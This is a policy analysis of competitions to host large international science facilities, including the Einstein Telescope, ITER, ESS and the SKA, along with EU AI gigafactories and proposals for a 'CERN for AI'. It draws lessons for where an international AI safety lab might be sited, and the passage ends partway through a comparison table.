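The Einstein Telescope would detect gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space caused by events such as collisions between black holes. It would use laser beams in tunnels 200 to 300 metres underground to measure very small changes in the tunnels' relative lengths. Three regions want to host it: Sardinia, Lusatia in eastern Germany, and the Meuse-Rhine region, where Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands meet. The contest was still open in early December 2026.

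The border region has the largest published pledges. The Dutch government notice *Ministerraad benoemt speciaal gezant Einstein Telescope* (Rijksoverheid, 2026) lists €870 million reserved by the Netherlands, €500 million promised by Flanders and €200 million by Wallonia. Flanders had offered €200 million in 2025, according to Global Construction Review's *Flanders to contribute €200m to €1bn cost of gravity wave telescope*. MeteoWeb's *Einstein Telescope, intesa fra Sassonia e Sardegna per 2 strutture gemelle* (2026) reported that Italy's research ministry has committed nearly €1 billion to the Sardinian bid.

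| Candidate | Main backers | Money pledged | Preferred design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meuse-Rhine | Netherlands, Flanders, Wallonia, North Rhine-Westphalia | €1.57 billion from the first three | At first one triangle; since November 2026, two detectors shared with Sardinia |
| Sardinia | Italy | Nearly €1 billion | Either design |
| Lusatia | Saxony | Germany had not chosen between its two sites in January 2026 | Two detectors shared with Sardinia |

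Germany's position is awkward because it has a stake in two rival bids. In January 2026, La Nación's *Ciencia* reported that the federal government was still comparing them. At the time, Germany was only an observer in the project, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Einstein Telescope*.

Candidates to host the Einstein Telescope are again building precursors. Maastricht has a small test facility, ETpathfinder, and plans a €52 million expansion with room for full-size versions of the telescope's mirror towers. IO+'s *ETpathfinder becomes permanent European research center* (2026) says the expansion strengthens the region's bid. Sardinia's president, Alessandra Todde, said in May that her region would open a laboratory for prototypes in July, according to MeteoWeb's *Einstein Telescope, Todde* (2026).

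Forecasts of the benefits have grown along with the pledges. In October 2024, the Government of the Netherlands' *Einstein Telescope in border region step closer* (2024) said every euro invested would pay for itself twice over. Five months later, Rijksoverheid's *Nederland, Duitsland en België slaan handen ineen voor Einstein Telescope* (2025) put the return at three to four times the investment. Basing a bid on the higher figure increases a government's risk of the winner's curse.

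### One triangle or two Ls

The governments have to choose the telescope's shape as well as its site. The original plan was a triangle with 10-kilometre sides, containing three overlapping detectors. The alternative is two L-shaped detectors about 1,200 kilometres apart, each with two 15-kilometre arms. Two bids can win if the governments choose the Ls, which have to be in different regions, but only one can win if they choose the triangle.

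More than 200 experts compared the designs without considering particular sites, and their report went to the governments' representatives on 7 October 2026. *Gesucht* (2026), a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, says that both designs meet the scientific requirements, but that two Ls would do well on a wider range of the most important measurements. Although two Ls carry more organisational risk and the triangle more technical risk, the experts thought several sites offered a better balance of opportunities and risks for running the project.

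They also expected the triangle's scientific instruments to cost more. That estimate leaves out the tunnels, so it does not show that two Ls would be cheaper overall. A triangle needs about 30 kilometres of main tunnel (3 × 10), while two Ls need about 60 (2 × 2 × 15). The total cost of either design is uncertain. Physics World gives a price of €2 billion, but Alessandro Variola, a physicist on the project, says in *Geometry Comparison Report and the cost estimate* that this early figure was surely too low.

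Sardegna Live's *Einstein Telescope, il rapporto premia la configurazione a doppia L* reported, citing the Italian project's website, that two Ls had come out best overall. According to the more cautious Max Planck summary, neither design is better in every respect. Still, the scientific case for sharing is much stronger than it was for the full SKA.

The experts did not compare the sites in their report, and they recommended settling the design first, on scientific and technical grounds. But the candidates can easily work out whom each design would help. The experts assessed a design with two L-shaped detectors about 1,200 kilometres apart. Sardinia is roughly that far from both Lusatia and the Meuse-Rhine region, which are only about 600 kilometres from each other. If the governments choose this design, Sardinia is therefore almost certain to get one detector, and the other two regions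 will compete for the second.

Sardinia and Saxony signed an agreement in January 2026 to seek one L-shaped detector each, and on 17 July German and Italian research institutions agreed to prepare a joint bid, as *Gemeinsame Bewerbung von Sardinien und der Lausitz* (2026) reported. Within Germany, the agreement also strengthened Saxony's case against the Meuse-Rhine site.

The Dutch government then changed its position. In early October its science minister, Rianne Letschert, asked the project's office to study cooperation with Italy, according to ANSA's *Einstein Telescope, l'Olanda torna in gioco e apre all'Italia*. By late November the governments of the Netherlands, Flanders and North Rhine-Westphalia had written to Italy proposing one L-shaped detector in the border region and one in Sardinia. Sardegna Live's *Einstein Telescope, prende quota l'ipotesi della doppia L con la Sardegna*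 reported the letter on 28 November, citing the Flemish broadcaster VRT.

Italy now has two possible partners, and each has a reason to offer it better terms. The border region's advantage is money, because its pledges and Italy's total more than €2.5 billion, whereas a triangle would attract only the winner's money. But the governments might offer less for half a telescope, and the Dutch and Belgian pledges predate the proposal to share. Lusatia's advantage is its existing agreement with Sardinia, although this is between two regional governments. Italy's research minister did attend the signing. If Italy accepts the border region's proposal, Lusatia will probably get nothing, and Germany will still have a share through North Rhine-Westphalia.

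The timetable has slipped too. In October 2024 the Dutch government expected a decision on the site in 2026. In January 2026 Nikhef's *EU activities on the Einstein Telescope* (2026) gave the date as the second quarter of 2027, and in July TU Dresden (2026) expected an announcement in late 2027. The candidates' detailed bids are due by the end of 2026, so the border region has had only weeks to turn its plan for a triangle into one for a shared telescope.

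## What winners and losers had received by 2026

The candidates for the Einstein Telescope are still competing on forecasts. ITER, the European Spallation Source and the Square Kilometre Array are far enough along to compare what governments agreed with what they have since paid and received. None of the three was fully operating by late 2026, so the comparison covers money, contracts and posts better than scientific results.

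### ITER's cost

In 2005 Europe agreed to pay half of an estimated €4.57 billion, or about €2.3 billion in 2000 prices. Its share of construction costs has since risen to €16.0 billion in 2008 prices, according to *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) from Fusion for Energy, the Barcelona agency that manages Europe's contribution. Even if prices rose by a quarter between 2000 and 2008, the original share would be only €2.9 billion in 2008 prices, so Europe's bill has grown more than fivefold. The newer figure also includes the agency's running costs until 2034 and an allowance for risk, so the comparison somewhat overstates the growth.

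Europe's construction bill is €23.3 billion in 2025 prices. Operating costs, projects with Japan and other obligations bring the total to €27.6 billion, of which Europe had paid €12.2 billion by the end of 2025. The estimate rose by about €0.9 billion (in 2008 prices) during 2025.

There is no comparable figure for ITER as a whole. Each member earns a fixed credit when it delivers a component, whatever the component cost to make. The members therefore pay for their own overruns, and Europe, which supplies the buildings as well as much of the machine, has the most to pay.

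### ITER's delays

ITER's dates have slipped repeatedly. Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER remains on track* gives the schedule that the members agreed in 2010, Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns* (2018) gives the next one, and 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* gives the current one. The last column of the table gives the start of experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel that should produce large amounts of fusion power.

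| Schedule | First experiments | Deuterium and tritium |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 |
| 2016 | End of 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The first column of dates makes the latest delay look longer than it is, because the older schedules aimed for a brief first test of an unfinished machine, while the 2024 schedule begins with a proper research programme. The date for the fuel experiments is a better measure, and it has slipped by 12 years since 2010. European auditors put the extra cost of the 2024 plan at €4.2 billion for the European Union and the agency's other funders, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*.

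Work has gone better under the new plan. In July 2026, Yves Belpomo, who runs ITER's building programme, reported in *Enjeux ITER* (Belpomo, 2026) that the project was getting 6% more done than scheduled. That month, workers lowered the sixth of the reactor's nine main sections into place almost six months early, though the schedule already included the earlier delays.

### The effect of dividing production

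ITER's members sometimes divide even a single type of component between them. Europe made ten of the large D-shaped magnets around the reactor vessel and Japan made nine, including a spare, as ITER's director-general explains in Barabaschi (2025), *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*. Three groups of suppliers each handled one stage of making the European magnets, while two suppliers in Japan each managed the whole process.

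Some components also travel a long way before they reach France. Japan, Europe and Russia make different parts of the divertor, which removes heat and waste from the bottom of the reactor. They send these parts to China for assembly, and the finished units then go to Cadarache.

Dividing the work among ITER's members created new industrial capacity. Before ITER, the world produced about 15 tonnes a year of the superconducting wire that the largest magnets needed. Nine suppliers in six of the members' territories raised output to as much as 100 tonnes a year. The factories finished the last of the magnets in 2025, after about 17 years.

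The worst manufacturing faults were in the vacuum vessel and its thermal shield. Some vessel sections had edges the wrong shape for welding, and cooling pipes on the shield had cracked. Workers had to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and lift out a section they had already installed, according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*.

A single supplier could have made either mistake. The cracks came from mechanical stress and traces of chlorine left by silver plating. But dividing production makes faults in shape harder to deal with, because sections from Korea and Italy have to meet within millimetres at a site far from both factories. The faults show how dividing production can go wrong, but there is no reliable estimate of how much of ITER's delay it caused.

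### What France pays and what its firms earn

France pays 20% of Europe's share of construction, or 9.09% of the total, which is close to its original commitment. In 2004, while Europe was competing with Japan for the site, France offered to double that commitment, but the current formula does not include that offer.

The formula also leaves out several costs that arise from the choice of site. France makes no special contribution to transport or to the research projects in Japan that helped persuade Japan to withdraw. Europe pays to move other members' components from the French port or airport to Cadarache, so taxpayers across the European Union are helping to pay for the long road journey from the sea, which was the main technical objection to the site.

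A host can pay late even when it is legally committed to paying. France cut its 2024 contribution from €126.6 million to €60 million and is supposed to make up the difference by the end of 2027. The European Union also cut the agency's 2021–2027 budget by €1.05 billion, or almost 19%.

French suppliers received about 60% of Fusion for Energy's contract payments between 2018 and 2024, or nearly €1.9 billion of €3.12 billion, according to CSIL's *Fusion for Energy Impact on Europe's Economy and Industrial Competitiveness (2018-2024)* (2026). CSIL, an Italian research institute, carried out the study for the agency. Italian suppliers received about 20%, Spanish suppliers 13%, and German suppliers no more than 3%. More than half of the money went to buildings, infrastructure and power supplies, which gave firms near the site an advantage.

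The seven ITER members share out the work between them, but Fusion for Energy awards Europe's part without regard to what each country has paid, so there is no fair return within Europe. CSIL thinks this is probably the best way to get a complicated machine built, but governments whose firms win little have complained about it.

### What Japan received

The table compares the main concessions to Japan with what had happened by 2026.

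| Promise in 2005 | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|
| A Japanese director-general | Japanese scientists or officials led ITER until 2015 |
| 20% of staff posts | At most 14.2% in July 2026 |
| Extra component orders | Nine of the 19 large D-shaped magnets, and other major parts |
| Research projects in Japan | New tokamak operated in 2023; centres opened at Rokkasho; second phase under way |
| European support for hosting a joint demonstration reactor | No joint project to bid for |

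Kaname Ikeda, Japan's first nominee, led ITER until 2010, and Osamu Motojima, also from Japan, led it until 2015. The directors-general since then have been French and then Italian. Japan held the top post for about a decade, while the members set up the organisation and placed many of the major orders.

Japan did less well on ordinary posts. Belpomo's breakdown of ITER's staff by member gives one share as 55.6%, evidently Europe's, and the others as no more than 14.2%. Japan's share must therefore be well below the 20% in the 2005 terms, while Europe's is well above its 40%. Too few Japanese candidates may have applied, so this does not show that Europe broke its promise. Reserving posts is of limited use if people do not want to move to the other side of the world.

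The component orders were more dependable. Besides the magnets, Japan makes the outer targets of the divertor and some of the gyrotrons, devices that heat the fuel with microwaves. When the 2024 plan required more heating, ITER turned to Japan and Russia for at least 40 extra gyrotrons. Japan's original share of the work led to more because the country had a proven supplier by then.

The largest joint research project is JT-60SA, a tokamak at Naka, the fusion centre Japan had passed over when it proposed Rokkasho for ITER. Europe supplied many of its main parts, including the magnets that encircle the vessel. JT-60SA produced its first plasma in October 2023, after an electrical fault in 2021 delayed it by about two years. Japan therefore had a large new tokamak running more than ten years before ITER was due to start. Rokkasho received a computing centre and a prototype accelerator for testing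 fusion materials.

Japan's compensation covered only design work for the materials-testing facility. Europe now plans to build a smaller version near Granada, Spain, and Fusion for Energy expects to spend €467 million on it.

Europe has not yet had to keep its promise about a joint demonstration reactor, the step between ITER and commercial power stations, because governments have mostly made their own plans. CSIL reports that a European project on that scale may be ten or more years away.

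### Was the compensation a burden?

In 2009 ESFRI said that Japan had received high compensation, "which is a burden for the ITER-Project in Cadarache". It gave no figures, and most of the money had not yet been spent.

The joint projects with Japan look like a small financial burden compared with Europe's total bill of €27.6 billion. Fusion for Energy expects to spend €96 million on the first phase and €576 million on the second, both in 2025 prices, which together equal 2.4% of that bill. The agency's accounts understate the cost of the first phase because several European governments supplied much of the equipment directly.

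A more cautious estimate uses the 2005 terms, under which Europe's commitments to Japan were worth about €796 million in 2000 prices, counting both component orders and research projects. Even if inflation had doubled that sum, it would be less than 6% of Europe's current bill. Most of the money also bought something useful. ITER now describes the joint projects as central to fusion research. It has reason to present the settlement favourably, but JT-60SA does let scientists prepare for experiments on the larger ITER machine.

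ESFRI's remark is more convincing if it refers to a burden on management. Moving orders to Japan added suppliers and made Europe dependent on work it did not control, and reserving the top post for one country narrowed the choice of leader. But the members had agreed to divide production before they chose the site, and the worst faults were in parts unrelated to the compensation: the vacuum vessel, made by Korea and Europe, and the thermal shield, made by Korea. The compensation to Japan was therefore at most a minor cause of ITER's difficulties.

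### The European Spallation Source

When construction began at Lund in 2014, the planners hoped to produce the first neutrons in 2019 and open to outside researchers in 2023. A revised plan in 2021 moved the opening to 2027. In 2026 the laboratory was in its final phase of installation and testing, according to ESS's *From vision to facility* (2026), and had not yet produced scientific results.

Sweden's partners have also had to wait, but the delay is worse for a host. Sweden committed its money early and expected part of its return from researchers and companies gathering around a working laboratory. Spain and Hungary, by contrast, made contributions that gave their own institutes work during construction.

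Hosting also involved costs outside Sweden's 35% share. Region Skåne, the regional government, bought and exchanged land to assemble the site, and carried the cost until ESS could take it over. Harald Lindström, the region's finance director, handled this while national negotiators were still looking for partners, so the region would have been left with the land if those partners had not come.

Denmark received the data centre in Copenhagen, a smaller facility that was less exposed to such risks because scientists there could start work long before the accelerator in Lund was finished.

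### The Square Kilometre Array

The members divided the telescope between South Africa and Australia in 2012. They capped the cost of building its first phase in 2013, and in 2015 they scaled back the design to stay within that cap.

| First-phase equipment | Earlier plan | After the cuts | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dishes in South Africa | 190 | 133 | 70% |
| Antenna stations in Australia | 1,024 | 512 | 50% |
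| New dishes in Australia | 60 | None; deferred | 0% |

Australia lost more on both counts. The main scientific argument for splitting the first phase had been that the 60 dishes would join Australia's precursor, ASKAP. Without them, ASKAP remained a separate telescope. South Africa's precursor, MeerKAT, is still due to become part of the larger array, which will have 197 dishes if the members complete the design.

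The cuts left the split in place. Each country kept one whole type of telescope, which the members could not easily take away without redesigning the project. The 60 dishes were easier to drop because they duplicated equipment in South Africa and depended on receivers that engineers were still developing.

The members had spent six weeks studying the split, but the legal agreements with the host countries took about ten years to put in place. Governments first had to write and ratify a treaty creating an intergovernmental observatory, which came into being in 2021. In Western Australia, the project also needed a land agreement with the Wajarri Yamaji people, the traditional owners of the site. That agreement was concluded in November 2022.

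The members approved construction in June 2021, at a cost of about €1.3 billion, plus €0.7 billion to run the observatory until 2030. The first-phase budget in 2012 was €350 million. Inflation explains only part of the increase, so the members are paying much more for a smaller telescope. They have not yet pledged enough for all of it, so the observatory aims first to build 80 new dishes and 307 antenna stations, and to add the rest if more money arrives.

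Four of the Australian stations produced their first image in March 2025. The second phase, in which South Africa was to receive about 3,000 dishes, has no construction budget. In 2012 South Africa had insisted on settling the sites for both phases at once, but the members could commit only to a location for the dishes, not to funding them.

### Contracts and lasting growth

Governments usually defend the cost of hosting by predicting economic growth. CSIL tested this prediction for ITER with a computer model of the European economy, which traces each payment through suppliers, wages and household spending. It compared the €5.6 billion that Europe spent through ITER-related programmes between 2018 and 2024 with three other uses of the same money. The table shows the difference in gross value added, a measure of output similar to GDP.

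| Alternative use of the money | Europe | France | Spain | Italy | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save it | +€5.95bn | +€3.8bn | +€0.8bn | +€0.6bn | +€0.3bn |
| Cut taxes | +€3.95bn | +€3.6bn | +€0.6bn | +€0.4bn | −€0.4bn |
| Invest it in a general programme | +€0.37bn | +€2.2bn | +€0.5bn | +€0.4bn | −€0.5bn |

The last row, which compares ITER with the general programme, is the most useful for judging it as an investment. The first row compares ITER with not spending the money at all, and almost any public spending would look good by that comparison. Relative to the general programme, Europe as a whole gained only €0.37 billion over seven years, less than 7% of the spending. France, Spain and Italy together gained about €3.1 billion, so the other countries together must have ended up about €2.7 billion worse off.

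ITER has therefore moved economic activity towards the host much more than it has created extra activity. That gives a French minister a good reason to compete for the site, and the other members a good reason to ask the host for a premium.

The same study gives a rough idea of what Spain gained from its consolation prize, the agency in Barcelona. Spain received about 13% of the contract payments and 22% of the agency's other spending, or roughly €950 million in all. CSIL links part of Spain's gain to administration at the agency, which spent €65 million on staff in 2025. Spain provides the agency's offices free, at a cost of about €3.2 million that year. The office was worth much less than a reactor, but it cost little to host and brought in money every year. The model does not separate the agency's effect from that of Spanish factories, so it cannot show how much Barcelona itself gained.

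Contracts can also change the firms that win them. CSIL compared 53 suppliers with similar firms that had no contract from the agency. Two years after signing, the suppliers employed about 10% more people, a difference significant at the 10% level. That is a fairly weak standard, especially because the researchers tested three outcomes. If the contracts had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 27% (1 − 0.9³).

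The researchers found no significant effect on the other two outcomes, turnover and total assets. The estimated rise in turnover was larger, at about 13%, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Two years may be too short for firms to turn new skills into sales. In CSIL's survey of 61 suppliers, 80% said the work had improved their reputation, while 47% reported higher turnover and 3% had set up a spin-off company. Firms that win such contracts may overstate the benefits, so the comparison with other firms is better evidence than the survey.

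Much of the employment in Cadarache is also temporary. Belpomo counted 2,500 to 3,000 subcontracted workers on the site in July 2026, compared with about 1,250 ITER Organization staff. In total, 5,794 people held access badges. Politicians in 2005 had talked of up to 10,000 jobs, though such forecasts often include jobs elsewhere. Maintenance will replace some of the building work, but CSIL warns that European suppliers have no project of similar size to move on to and could lose skills they gained from ITER.

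### Which promises held best

Promises of fixed sums and buildings have been the most reliable. Japan has its tokamak and the centres at Rokkasho, Spain has had its agency since 2007, and Denmark has its data centre. Several were late, but each had its own budget and could go ahead while the main facility was delayed. Promises of orders for components were almost as reliable, because ITER could not be finished without the parts.

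Posts gave Japan less influence over time. It chose the first two directors-general, but the second left in 2015, and its share of the staff fell short of the agreed figure. A government that wants lasting influence would do better to ask for votes, which do not depend on who applies for a job.

Promises of future projects have produced the least. Japan is still waiting for a joint demonstration reactor, and South Africa for the second phase of its telescope. No one has openly broken either promise, but both depended on later governments agreeing to spend billions, which the governments that made them could not guarantee.

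## Offers to host AI institutes and computing centres, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have offered to host AI summits, a governance organisation and large computing centres. Only the computing centres have led to a formal contest with published rules, and that contest was still open in early December 2026.

### Britain, China and Switzerland

Britain moved first, in June 2023, when its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he wanted the country to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. That November his government held the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and announced a national AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Britain funds and runs the institute, so it didn't need another government's consent to put it in London. Other countries set up their own institutes, and in 2024 several of them formed a network, with the United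 States as its first chair. The network coordinates work that the members do at home, so the members had much less to compete over than those of a single laboratory would.

China obtained the seat of an intergovernmental organisation. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, much as Germany had proposed the XFEL together with its site in Hamburg. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The agreement names Shanghai as the headquarters.

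The organisation aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair" (The Standard, *World AI Cooperation Organisation launched with 29 countries signing in Shanghai*, 2026). That work needs offices and diplomats, but a safety lab would also need researchers and a great deal of computing power.

In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris that Europe wanted to repeat CERN's success in AI. This gave Switzerland an opening to offer a site, but the Swiss communications ministry said there were no concrete discussions about joining or hosting such a facility, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. The ministry said it was "generally open to such collaborations", which is not an offer to host. A Commission spokeswoman said the plan was normally meant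 for EU countries and that the comparison with CERN was symbolic.

Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that campaigns for a "CERN for AI", thought Switzerland still had a chance because nobody had settled the locations. The Commission's plan became the gigafactory programme, whose rules now require every site to be in an EU member state.

Switzerland did win the right to host an AI summit, which will take place in Geneva in June 2027. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the cost at about CHF6 million. The government chose Fabiola Gianotti, who led CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate.

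### How the gigafactory contest works

An AI gigafactory is a very large computing centre for training and running AI models. Companies will build and operate the centres with public support. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries jointly fund supercomputers, is running the selection contest. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (30 July 2026) announced up to seven gigafactories, which the undertaking expects to be spread over at least seven member states.

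The table gives the main terms from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), which counts processors in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. JUPITER, the most powerful of the EU's existing AI computing centres, has about 24,000 H100 equivalents.

| | Medium-sized | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Projects to be chosen | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum processors, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum processors after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
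| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum power for computing after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |

Participating countries must at least match the EU's funding. Eighteen countries, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden, had signed the joint purchasing agreement by the launch, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

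Evaluators mark each bid out of 100, with 40% for technical quality, 20% for potential impact and 40% for financial feasibility, and reject any bid below 60. A formula then combines this mark with the size of the centre, the services it would offer and the price of its computing time. Bidders need an average annual turnover of more than €200 million and experience of building and running data centres.

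EuroHPC JU published these weights before anyone bid, as the Siting Group did for the Square Kilometre Array. It also tried to keep interested governments out of the judging. Its guidance, written before the contest opened, says member states will have no role in the evaluation and should not discuss future bids with particular consortia. But the separation is incomplete. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the governments of Spain and Catalonia both belong to the Spanish consortium.

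### How much the public pays

The EU and the participating countries will buy computing time from the gigafactories instead of giving them construction grants. They will pay for five years, starting when a centre is ready to operate, so the companies have to raise the money for construction first.

The EU can pay at most 17% of what a project spends on computing equipment. If the participating countries pay the same amount, public money covers up to 34% of that spending. Buildings, general utilities and running costs are left out of the calculation, so the public share of the whole project is smaller. For a gigafactory that costs €4 billion to build, including €3 billion for computing equipment, the EU could pay up to €510 million. If the participating countries matched that, public funding would total €1.02 billion, about a quarter of the construction cost.

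The largest sums on offer may also be hard to obtain. To receive the full €1 billion from the EU, a large project would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment alone (1 ÷ 0.17). EuroHPC JU estimates that an entire gigafactory would cost at least €4–5 billion.

Most of the public money is also uncertain. The EU's contribution could total €5 billion, but only €1 billion is available under its current budget. The other €4 billion depends on a budget for 2028–2034 that governments have not yet agreed. Bidders must still include a binding plan for the expansion this money would support. South Africa was in a similar position with the second phase of the Square Kilometre Array, which had an agreed site but no budget.

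A host government has to pay only if EuroHPC JU selects a project on its territory. Countries without a gigafactory can still buy computing time from one elsewhere. A country whose bid fails therefore loses less than Japan or Spain did in the ITER contest.

### From 76 proposals to repeated delays

The European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025) reports that an informal call that year drew 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states. The Commission later put the number of proposals at 77. The respondents expected to buy at least three million processors in total. The proposals were not formal applications, and making one did not commit anyone to paying, which was also true of the 22 sites that governments offered for CERN's second laboratory in the 1960s.

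The formal contest has gone more slowly. The Commission planned to open it by the end of 2025 but opened it in July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids alone is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

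The later delays had more specific causes. On 5 November EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for bids for the medium-sized centres to 4 February 2027. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that some governments had not finished the budget procedures they needed to commit money. The original plan was for governments to commit money before the contest opened. On 25 November EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the large centres again, to 30 December, to give bidders more time to prepare. It had therefore made no awards by early December and expected to make the first in 2027.

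Henna Virkkunen, the responsible European commissioner, called the first postponement very regrettable but said that projects worth billions required several countries and companies to work together. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* passes on a different explanation from three participants in the process. They doubted that enough companies would rent computing power to train their own models, and complained that the real public share was much lower than 34%. They were right about the share but exaggerated in saying that public money covered only the chips, because EuroHPC JU's guidance also counts memory, storage, networking and software as computing equipment.

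### Who is bidding

Most of the bidders are companies, and governments support them with money, permits and electricity. Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain backed bids for the three large centres, according to Sofokleous10's *Η Ελλάδα στις χώρες που διεκδικούν τα AI gigafactories της ΕΕ* (2026). In Italy, Genoa, Pavia and Milan have come up as possible locations, but Key4biz's *Gigafactory AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato* describes the contest as more between large industrial groups than between cities. The telecoms company TIM and the postal company Poste Italiane hope to lead the Italian bid.

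Portugal's government has supported the country's bid with a grid guarantee and public money. On 26 November it guaranteed a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes for a winning Portuguese site, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). It had already authorised up to €200 million for computing time between 2027 and 2033, ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026) reported. The host of a large gigafactory must pay exactly that amount in the first phase. The government estimates total investment in Portugal at about €4 billion, most of which would have to come from other sources. The grid guarantee may matter as much to investors as the money, because a gigafactory cannot run without a large and reliable power supply.

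Several countries would rather share a gigafactory than compete for one. Portugal and Spain agreed in March 2026 to study a joint bid on equal terms, and were still negotiating it in late November. Italy has discussed a joint bid with Greece. If both pairs went ahead, the five countries backing large centres would support only three bids for three awards. There could be more bids if one of the five supported more than one consortium or if other countries entered the competition.

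The telecoms companies Telia and Nokia formed a consortium with three other firms to build an AI gigafactory spread across Oulu in Finland, the Tallinn area in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a site in Sweden they had not yet chosen. They argue that this would let them use several sources of low-carbon electricity and depend less on any single place, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

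EuroHPC JU set rules in advance for projects shared between countries. A project can have one site in each country, but at least one site must eventually reach 75,000 processors. If only one does, the EU divides its money in proportion to the sites' sizes. For example, if a large project starts with 40,000 processors in one country and 10,000 in another, the first site gets €160 million of the EU's €200 million and the second gets €40 million. If two sites both reach 75,000, they get equal shares. Each government pays only for the site in its own country.

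The members of the Square Kilometre Array, by contrast, worked out how to divide their telescope in six weeks, after a committee recommended a single host. Computing is also easier to divide than most scientific equipment. But the gigafactory rules require the sites to work as one system under one management, so a group of governments cannot put unrelated data centres into the same bid.

### Why a gigafactory is not a safety lab

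Gigafactories are industrial computing sites, not safety labs. EuroHPC JU calls them "advanced industrial AI facilities" and expects them to cover their costs by selling services to businesses, researchers and public bodies. These services may include tools that check whether an AI system follows the law or that block harmful output. Customers would use these tools on their own systems, whereas a safety lab would employ scientists to find out how to make advanced AI safe.

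A safety lab could rent computing time at a gigafactory, but an international lab might find the conditions awkward. Operators must screen users, and a public oversight body must approve any agreement with a non-EU organisation that might raise security concerns. The rules also do not require the centres to handle classified information, which could matter to a lab studying dangerous capabilities.

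### What proposals for a joint lab say about location

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has proposed a research institution whose core mission would be trustworthy AI. Its first report, *CERN for AI*, recommends one talent hub, where the researchers would work together, and one to five separate computing hubs. The European weather centre already works in a similar way, with its headquarters in Reading and its supercomputer in Bologna. The think tank put the cost at €35 billion over three years, compared with €27.6 billion over decades for Europe's entire contribution to ITER.

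The think tank's second report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), estimates the cost at €30–35 billion for the first three years. Most of the money would come from the EU, member countries and selected private partners, with some from licensing technology and renting out computers. The first members would be the countries of the European Economic Area, which includes the EU, and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The report has chapters on research, governance, membership, funding and law, but none on location.

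Petropoulos and colleagues favour setting up the lab as a joint undertaking under EU law, like EuroHPC JU, which could still affect who can host it. Countries outside the EU can take part in EuroHPC JU, but it restricts gigafactory sites to EU members. If the new lab copied that rule, Britain, Switzerland and Canada could pay for it and help run it but could not host it. They might want this settled before joining, since Britain and Switzerland have both shown an interest in hosting international AI events. However, a joint undertaking does not have to adopt this restriction, which reflects the EU's wish to control its own computing infrastructure.

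Other writers have used the name "CERN for AI" for quite different projects. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found "overlapping and competing descriptions" of what such an organisation would do, and sorted them into five concepts. Supporters of the gigafactories and of the Centre for Future Generations' lab both invoke CERN, though the two projects differ widely.

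| | EU gigafactories | Centre for Future Generations' lab |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Provide computing services | Research and build trustworthy AI |
| Sites | Up to seven projects, some with several sites | One talent hub and one to five computing hubs |
| Expected cost | About €30 billion | €30–35 billion over the first three years |
| Main funders | Private companies | The EU, member countries and selected private partners |
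| Countries that could host | EU members | Not specified in the main recommendations |

A host's offer would have to suit the type of facility. A computing centre needs cheap, dependable electricity, which is why Portugal promised a grid connection. A talent hub needs a place where researchers want to live and can easily get permission to work. A government that says it is open to a "CERN for AI", as Switzerland did, has not said which of these it would provide or how much it would pay.

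RAND's objection means that governments would have to agree on what to build before they could usefully compare sites, though it does not rule out any particular project. ITER's members agreed on what to build before any government had offered a site.

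## What these contests predict for an international AI safety lab

Seven past contests are the best guide to how governments would choose a site for an AI safety lab. The times in the table run from when the finalists emerged to when governments settled on a site, except for CERN II, where the count starts from the first 22 offers.

| Contest | Finalists | Expert verdict | Short-list to decision | Host's share | Compensation | Split? |
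|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, 1952 | Geneva, Arnhem, Copenhagen, Longjumeau | All suitable | About 2 months | Just under 4%, plus land | Temporary theory group in Copenhagen | No |
| CERN II, 1971 | Five new sites, all dropped for Geneva | No clear winner | Over 5 years | No new host | None | No |
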